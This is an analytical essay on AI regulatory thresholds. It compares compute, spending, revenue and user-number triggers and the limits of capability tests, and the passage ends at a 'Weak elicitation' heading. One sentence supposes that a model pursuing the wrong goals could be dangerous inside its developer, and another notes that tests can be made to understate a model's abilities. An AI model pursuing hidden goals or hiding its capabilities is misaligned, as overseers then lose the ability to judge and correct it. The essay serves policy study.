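The 10²⁶ figure goes back to President Biden's order of October 2023. The order described the models of concern by their abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons. It then directed the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and set interim thresholds. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold was sensible because a general one can miss a small, specialised model that is dangerous in its own field.

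The order also covered hardware. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a reporting duty for data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a data centre would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under 12 days. A government that knows where these data centres are has some idea of who could exceed the training threshold, even if no company reports a training run.

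President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that it still showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting. That claim may be too strong, since nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US Congress. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

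- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The spending test matters for a company that is well funded but has little revenue yet. Such a company has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but it would have all the duties in Anthropic's proposal. These are heavier than California's: testing for four kinds of catastrophic risk, a public risk report every six months, and regular review by an independent evaluator. The proposal also sets out options for letting an agency fine developers or block releases.

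The conditions apply to the developer, and a covered developer's risk reports would discuss every model it offers to outside users, including small distilled models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and says a capability threshold may make sense "over time", but it doesn't propose one now.

### Three models under five rules

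Suppose three developers have each trained a single model:

- The rich lab's model is capable and took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer earns $5 billion a year from AI.
- The distilled model is very capable and took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the training of the larger model it learned from. Its developer earns $20 million.
- The weak model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but something went wrong and it performs poorly. Its developer earns $50 million and spends $300 million on research.

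| Rule | Rich lab's model | Distilled model | Weak model | Can anyone correct the result for one model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties | None unless designated | Full duties unless rebutted | Yes, the developer or the Commission |
| SB 53 | None | None | Lighter duties | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Lighter duties at most | No |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | None | None | Reporting | No |
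| Anthropic's proposal | Full duties | None | None | No |

The American laws get the order of risk backwards here. They cover only the model that can't do much, because they start from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and neither of the capable models reaches it. The invented numbers were chosen to show this, but the rich lab's model isn't far-fetched, given what McCandlish said about Claude.

The EU rules classify the rich lab's model correctly from the start and provide a way to correct the weak model's classification. The weak model's developer could submit its poor benchmark scores and would have a good case, but it would have to meet the full duties until the Commission agreed. The rich lab could also contest its model's classification but would struggle, because its own test results would count against it.

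No rule covers the distilled model at first. Only the EU could add it later, and probably not quickly, because the best evidence would come from benchmarks and users after release. A developer with $20 million in revenue is unlikely to have 10,000 business customers in the EU, so the Commission would have to base its decision on what the model can do. New York's original distillation clause wouldn't have covered the model either, because 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, well under the clause's $5 million threshold.

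Anthropic's proposal excludes the distilled model under both its compute test and its money test. If Congress later replaced the FLOP test with a capability test but kept the money test, the small developer would still be exempt. The money test clearly helps the weak model's developer, who avoids expensive duties for a harmless product. Whether that benefit is worth the risk of missing the distilled model depends on how many small developers can build dangerous models, and distillation increases that number.

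### What counts as training compute

These results depend on agreed FLOP counts, but each rule counts FLOP differently. The EU has the most detailed method. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The guidelines extend this to all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which includes RL and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. A developer that generated 100 samples and kept the best 10 should count the compute for all 100.

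The guidelines leave out several things that also help to produce a strong model:

- the training of a teacher model used for distillation
- the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL
- experiments that only taught the researchers something
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available

The choice of what to count matters a great deal in the previous section's distillation example, where training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generating its outputs took 10²⁵ and training the student took 5 × 10²⁴. Counting the student alone gives half the EU threshold. Adding the outputs, as the guidelines require if the outputs are private, gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Adding the teacher's training would give more than 30 times the threshold. Under the EU's method, a developer that generated the outputs with less compute could still stay below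 the threshold. Harned describes a company that trains a large teacher, never sells it in the EU, and sells a nearly equal student there. He adds that the Act's capability criteria might cover the student anyway.

For the arithmetic, the guidelines offer two formulas. The first uses hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. Ten thousand A100 chips running at 40% of their peak of 312 trillion operations per second would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 93 days. The second formula, for some large language models, uses the design of the model:

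C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. All operations count equally whatever number format the chips use, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵. This makes the threshold a range instead of an exact cutoff, but the problem is small compared with the gaps between compute and capability.

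SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. If a model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data, the EU's method would give 1.1 × 10²⁶, while a plain reading of SB 53 would give 9 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. Anthropic's framework refers only to "training FLOP" and leaves the definition to lawmakers.

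The Commission treats a company that improves another's model as the developer of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for additional training that uses more than a third of the original compute. RL can improve a model a lot with less than that. For example, the RL behind the large gains of DeepSeek's R1-Zero added only about 20% to the base model's compute, so an outside company that did the same work would have fallen short of the one-third mark.

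When a developer improves its own model, the Commission treats every version from the same pretraining run as one model. The duty to assess risk continues across all versions, so a jump in capability like the one from GPT-4o to o3 should prompt a new assessment even if the FLOP count barely changes. But models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, and the Commission accepts that the same reading may extend this grace period to a new release built on an old pretraining run.

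None of these rules count the compute used when people run the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but in this example a model trained with a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold would have the ability that the threshold is supposed to detect.

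### Who can change the numbers

In California only the legislature can change the threshold, but SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York's legislature has already rewritten its test once, before the law took effect. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department replace the interim numbers, but the order ended before the department had finished its rules. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

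The European Commission has the strongest mandate. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology, and it can do so without a new law. It had not done so as of July 27, 2026, when the threshold was still 10²⁵. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

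It isn't obvious whether the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should rise or fall, because the answer depends on what the threshold is for. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to pick out the leading models. The EU's class consists of models that match the most advanced ones, which the guidelines say isn't a fixed level of capability. If leading developers keep using more compute, a model at 10²⁵ FLOP falls further behind them. But if the aim is to catch a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, improving algorithmic efficiency seems to call for a lower threshold.

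The Act defines the class by comparison with the frontier, but it also defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health and safety, which doesn't shrink when another model becomes stronger. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the presumption from many ordinary models, but also from the rich lab's model at 8 × 10²⁵. The Commission would then have to designate that model individually, using the same procedure it needs for the distilled one.

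## Which indicator should decide who is examined first?

The argument over the EU's threshold rests on the assumption that training compute should be the first filter. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether compute can serve that purpose, and whether money, user numbers or the size of the developer would work better.

### The case for compute

In their rough ranking of eleven indicators, Heim and Koessler rate compute's correlation with risk as medium, below pretraining loss and capability evaluations. Compute comes out ahead on practical grounds because it is easy to measure, known early and open to outside checks. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

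Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to fake. A developer can make a model do badly on a test while keeping its abilities, but a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A company that stays below the threshold this way has therefore probably reduced the risk too. The argument assumes that methods stay the same, and Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms weaken it, though they regard these as normal progress, not evasion.

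Under their plan, if tests of a model above the threshold find nothing dangerous, its developer can drop any early precautions, such as extra security. Compute should not determine which lasting safeguards a model needs, and most AI rules shouldn't depend on it at all. Discrimination in hiring, for example, comes from how an employer uses a model, whatever the model's size.

Choosing models by their actual risks instead of their compute could be expensive. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models above 10²⁶ operations, and asked whether rules should be based on a system's actual risks instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics like Newsom, points out that somebody would then have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. That would mean thousands of tests, mostly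 on models that obviously pose no such danger, and many startups couldn't afford them. By contrast, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that when a threshold requires only registration, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

Developers can also check where they stand against a published threshold, which makes even a crude one more predictable than unstated criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified.

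*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes the legal case for using compute. Laws need objective triggers that people can check, and many policy proposals refer only to "advanced systems" without saying which ones they mean. A compute threshold would specify which systems are covered. The article treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny and says there must be a procedure for updating it.

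Compute could matter even where no statute sets a threshold. Under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, a court might take a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen harm. An agency might use compute as evidence in a national security assessment, or when weighing the costs and benefits of a rule. Compute would be one piece of evidence among several, so its imprecision would matter less than in a strict cutoff. But courts should be wary of the reverse argument, that a small run made harm unforeseeable, now that models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier. Heim also co-wrote this article, so it extends the original case but doesn't independently support it.

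### The case against

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

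Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters rather than operations. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one under the EU guidelines' formula if it trains on 22 times as much text. Some of the small models may therefore have caught up by using more compute than the larger ones. The later figures for o3 and the 2026 Claude models support Hooker's conclusion better.

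Hooker also objects that the White House and the EU did not explain why they set their thresholds at 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ rather than higher or lower. To justify a threshold scientifically, researchers would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and they have a poor record of doing so. For example, xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold for biological models by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler also have doubts about that threshold. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models need, so a great many groups could reach a threshold low enough to cover them.

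Hooker also objects that two models with the same FLOP count can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. That is a good reason not to judge a model by its compute, but not a good reason to skip examining it, since the examination should reveal the difference. Heim and Koessler make a similar reply to her criticisms in general, saying that she overlooks the limited role they give to thresholds.

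The reply works for false alarms, because later tests can correct them. It is much weaker for misses, because nobody tests a model that the filter passes over. Misses have also become more likely. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let models skip several generations. But OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, within months of their paper.

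*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the information regulators lose when progress stops depending on ever larger pretraining runs. Those runs needed scarce chips and energy, so officials could see who was attempting one and roughly predict how capable the model would be. Compute used to run a model is harder to regulate because a threshold that included it would depend on how each customer runs the model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. However, this compute helps only up to a point, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much for its answers might be unable to use most of it.

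After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compare possible thresholds by when the value becomes known, how far experts agree on measuring it, and whether outsiders can verify it. They count all three as strengths of compute, although verification needs someone who can monitor the chips. They still conclude that compute "should not be used alone", and that if regulators use it, it may work best as a cheap initial screen.

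This is closer to Heim and Koessler's position than it sounds, since both want a crude screen followed by a proper examination. The practical difference is that the California group emphasizes other ways of bringing models under scrutiny more, such as the EU's power to designate models and its panel of scientists. It also advises regulators to start from the purpose of the rule. For example, a rule against misuse should ideally select models by their results on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a rule to protect startups could use revenue or the number of employees.

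### Training cost, revenue and users

A fixed training-cost threshold, unlike a compute threshold, corresponds to more compute as prices fall. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test so that falling prices wouldn't bring in ever smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cost test already required more compute than the operations test. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum will buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one doubling.

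A dollar buys about 39% more compute each year, so a fixed dollar threshold allows more compute each year even if no one changes it. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the effective compute available just under the threshold grows about fourfold annually. This spares small companies but makes it more likely that models that should be examined are missed. If a model is examined only when it exceeds both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, adding the cost threshold can only exempt models, not catch ones that the compute threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues add that costs are difficult to compare between developers, presumably in part because some rent their chips and others own them.

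Revenue can identify a successful company that trains efficiently, but it comes too late to select a new laboratory's first model. User numbers also come late, but unlike compute, they reflect how far a failure could spread. For this reason, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users.

User numbers are a poor guide to other dangers. Heim and Koessler point out that thieves can steal a model before anyone has used it, and that a model pursuing the wrong goals may be dangerous inside the company that built it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know how many people use it. User numbers make more sense as an additional trigger for examination after release, when they can identify widely used models that the compute filter missed.

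### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose selecting companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute as a whole, exceeds some amount. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

One of their reasons is that compute counts miss strong models. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, even though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Another is that the counts will get harder to define. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? If a covered model helps invent a design that needs much less compute, should models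 built with that design be covered too? Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

A spending test avoids most of these questions because it doesn't matter which model the money went into. It would also cover the kind of company Kaplan describes, which stays at the frontier without any very large training run. It suits dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of valuable training methods or sabotage by an employee. Officials can apply the rules before a company has finished a model, or while it uses one only internally.

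The California group generally opposes using a developer's characteristics to decide who is examined first. It argues that small organisations can build influential and risky models, and gives DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by headcount at the time. A test of company size could also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying out AI.

Much of this objection concerns ordinary measures of business size, and the group warns against measures "that do not consider the specifics of the AI industry". Yearly spending on AI research is specific to the industry, so it would exclude a supermarket chain that is experimenting with chatbots and include a laboratory with few employees and an enormous budget for chips. The DeepSeek half of the objection still applies, because a company that gets strong results cheaply can stay below any spending threshold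 high enough to spare ordinary startups. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research, which may be almost as hard as deciding what counts as training.

| First filter | What it catches that compute misses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Very little | Cheap strong models, and more of them as prices fall |
| AI research spending | Rich developers with small training runs; internal work | Small developers with strong models |
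| Company revenue | Successful developers that train efficiently | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet |
| Number of users | Modest models that very many people rely on | Anything dangerous before release |
| Headcount | Almost nothing relevant | Small laboratories with large budgets |

AI research spending is the most useful addition to compute because it covers the large developers that a FLOP threshold has started to miss. Requiring both, as Anthropic's proposal does, would be a mistake because a model would go unexamined whenever either measure was low. Letting either measure trigger an examination is better for a first filter with light duties. This produces more false alarms, but they impose little burden at this stage.

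### Can regulators fix an outdated threshold by resetting it?

Ansari calls rising algorithmic efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Defenders of thresholds say regulators can simply change the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that an updated threshold will still work poorly if compute has become a poor guide.

Which side is right depends on how evenly efficiency gains are spread across developers. If every developer's efficiency improves at the same rate, the models with the most compute are still the strongest, and the regulator only needs to move the compute threshold. If one developer gains much more than others from reinforcement learning or distillation, ranking models by compute gives the wrong order, and moving the threshold can't correct it.

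But a first filter can rank models in the wrong order and still work, as long as the dangerous ones are examined. A safety margin can achieve that if the errors aren't too large. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about tenfold for future improvements after pretraining. Estimates at the time put the gains from such improvements at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a tenfold margin would have covered many of them but not the largest.

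Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give some idea of what the margin costs. They projected how much compute the world would use for AI, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold, with 90% intervals in brackets:

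| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

On these figures, a tenfold margin roughly triples the number of models in 2026 and doubles it in 2028. An agency could probably handle 77 notifications, though perhaps not 77 full safety reviews. The forecasts are less certain than the intervals suggest. Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, but they had also used data from those years to build it. Their database leaves out obscure models, which makes the counts too low. But if leading developers now need fewer very large runs, as McCandlish's statement about Claude suggests, the count above 10²⁶ may be too high.

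Regulators who do move the threshold have to choose a direction. Suppose it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest training run is 10²⁶, efficiency triples every year and the largest run grows fourfold every year. After three years, the main options look like this:

| Policy | Threshold after three years | Equivalent at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it as efficiency improves | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
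| Leave it alone | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Keep it at a tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Lowering the threshold keeps it at the same level of capability, but it soon covers far too many developers. At 2024 prices, a run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $260,000, which many universities and startups could afford. Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. If society gets better at defending itself, or if AI helps defenders more than attackers, a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

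Raising the threshold keeps the group small. Transformer suggests doing this in steps, after tests have shown that models of a given size aren't dangerous. Each increase would then rest on evidence, which is better than raising the threshold just because too many companies have reached it. But the evidence goes out of date. A test of today's models at 10²⁶ FLOP is a poor guide to what a developer could do with the same compute in three years.

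Tying the threshold to the frontier makes the increases automatic. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. The regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time so that developers know it in advance. But as the table shows, the rule would eventually exempt models far stronger than those it covered at the start. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

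Hooker prefers a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released that year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab she then led, also recommends dynamic thresholds. But a percentile cutoff can't be finalized until the year ends, and many small releases would move it even if nothing had changed at the frontier.

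The frontier can also be defined by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover an efficient model whatever its FLOP count, but only once somebody had tested it. The number of systems covered would also depend on the pace of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, the definition covers systems up to 14 points below the best model. If progress slowed to 7 points a year, it would cover only those within 7 points, even though the excluded systems had become no safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and concede that cruder measures, such as compute and spending, are easier to administer.

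A regulator who wants both to follow the frontier and to catch known dangers as they come to require less compute could use two thresholds. One would rise with the frontier and trigger thorough testing for new abilities. The other would stay near 10²⁵ FLOP, or fall slowly, and require only a notification and a short test for known dangers such as help with biological weapons. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties should come with higher thresholds.

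Even then, the small developer's distilled model from the earlier comparison of laws, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below both thresholds and any sensible spending test. The regulator would need capability results or an outsider who noticed the model to find it.

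## How much weight can a capability test bear?

A good test could catch the distilled model that falls below every FLOP and spending threshold. If evaluators showed that the model helps novices build weapons, its small FLOP count would no longer matter. Tests could also help the developer of the weak model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train but can't do much. Many people therefore want capability to override compute, which the EU's AI Act allows in principle. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations to pretraining loss as a common measure, though Mowshowitz complained before Kaplan's post that the company hadn't named a concrete one.

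However, it is easier to show that the distilled model is capable than that the weak one is not. One convincing success shows that a model has an ability, while repeated failures may only mean that the evaluators didn't elicit its best performance.

### How companies use capability thresholds

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why capability became the usual choice. Ideally a company would set a threshold for risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have accident records and understand how aircraft fail. AI companies have neither the records nor the understanding for their own systems, so their risk estimates are very rough.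 They use capability because it is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is.

A capability threshold's main gap is that it reveals little about how people will use the system. A model with extensive virology knowledge poses a different risk behind a monitored account than as a free download. Meta tries to deal with this in its framework by starting from outcomes. It describes catastrophes and the ways someone might cause them, then assesses whether the model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios.

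In practice a developer usually begins with cheap tests and moves to expensive ones if the cheap ones can't settle the matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the methods its members use:

| Assessment | What evaluators do | What would clear the model | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare its benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | Consistently lower scores | Near a danger level, a small gain in score can matter a lot |
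| Bottleneck | Test a skill that experts think novices need to cause serious harm | Novices using the model stay well below expert level | The experts may pick the wrong skill, or attackers may combine two models |
| Threat simulation | Ask people to attempt a safe version of an attack, with and without the model | The model adds little to their success | The study may be too small or too unlike a real attack |

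Comparing benchmark scores is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier. If a stronger model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer adds safeguards as a precaution or runs a simulation. Some frameworks specify the safeguards for each capability in advance, while others require the developer to reassess the risk with the safeguards in place.

The Forum's paper on thresholds leaves open how a company should decide that a model has crossed one, and a dispute from November 2026 shows that this can be difficult even with a lot of evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before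 AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, read METR's public report on the company and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

A threshold written as a test score would leave less to argue about. But the score would be only a proxy for what the company cares about, and the test might soon become too easy for models.

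### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To combine many benchmarks into one score, the ECI gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as models get better. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, links the three:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Far below that point the model gets almost everything wrong (or does no better than guessing), and far above it the model gets almost everything right. Here are the expected scores on three invented benchmarks:

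| Model's ability | Difficulty 150, slope 0.1 | Difficulty 150, slope 0.3 | Difficulty 120, slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 5% | 88% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% | 98% |

The abilities, difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that together best reproduce the published scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to place them all on one scale.

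The fitted values are only relative. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added ten to every ability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by setting the ability scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by hand.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a ten-point gap is about eight and a half months of progress at the frontier. It doesn't mean that one model is 10% more capable, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in benchmark scores. In the table, going from 150 to 160 adds 23 percentage points on one test, 45 on another and 3 on the last.

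A ten-point gap also may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The spacing depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same type of S-curve. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but would stretch some gaps and shrink others, while leaving the ranking mostly unchanged.

The ranking is also uncertain when scores are close. Epoch AI puts o3 about 2.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models' 90% intervals overlap. A ten-point gap is well beyond that uncertainty.

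A capability score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI cautions that its measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may be slower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

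### What an overall score can hide

A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how well a model can hack, and an overall score is a poor guide to that. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

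A rough calculation suggests that little of this drop would show up in an index. If the hacking test had a slope of 0.1, the drop would equal about eight points of ability on that test. If the test were one of 40 benchmarks with equal influence, the overall score would fall by only about 0.2 points, much less than the margin of error. Likewise, a developer could make a model considerably better at hacking and barely raise its overall score.

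The example also shows why a regulator should ask what a score is being compared with. After Moonshot's change, the new Kimi model scored 81% on the test, while the previous one scored 33%. The new model is still far better at hacking, so a comparison with the old one couldn't have cleared it, even though doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% sounds like a substantial safety measure. Whether 81% is dangerous depends on what the tasks were and how closely they resemble real attacks.

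### When models outgrow the tests

Evaluators estimate a model's ability by finding some tasks it can do and others it can't. Once the model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test is saturated. The test still gives a lower bound on the model's ability, but hardly any upper bound.

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, one working week, a regulator couldn't have determined from this measurement whether Opus 4.6 was covered. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to around 8 or 20. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

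The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR times people doing its tasks and pays them at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks, with two people attempting each, would cost at least $800,000 and take 16,000 hours of skilled work. A government could afford that, but it might find it harder to recruit enough experienced programmers who can spend a month on a test.

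METR added harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that on the tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the best public models would reach 160 hours in roughly nine months, so evaluators would need to start building the next set of tasks almost as soon as they finished the current one.

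Some of the new tasks require judgment, which is hard to score however long the task is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that a long time horizon on software tasks is weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can simply check the answer.

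When models become too capable for the available tests, developers may rely on opinion instead. Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could take over AI research were no longer hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher there. They said no. They knew the work well, but a regulator might reasonably hesitate to rely on a developer's survey of its own employees.

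### Do the tests exaggerate?

Critics of time horizons mostly worry about the opposite error, that the tests make models look too capable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It also says its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

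Errors in the human times matter more for some uses than for others. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ranking and the doubling time would stay the same. A legal threshold of 40 hours depends on the absolute number, so a model would reach it when its correct horizon was only 20 hours.

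Data from inside an AI developer seem to support the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, far below METR's 27 hours. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that benchmark-based charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

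Naam's argument is strong against forecasts of automated research, but a weaker reason to relax about misuse. Research at OpenAI depends on context and judgment. Breaking into a computer system is more like one of METR's tasks, because the attacker has a definite goal and can usually tell whether the attempt worked. A test can therefore exaggerate a model's usefulness in research and still measure its usefulness to a hacker fairly accurately. This is less clear for biological weapons, where much of the difficulty is in laboratory work.

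### Weak elicitation

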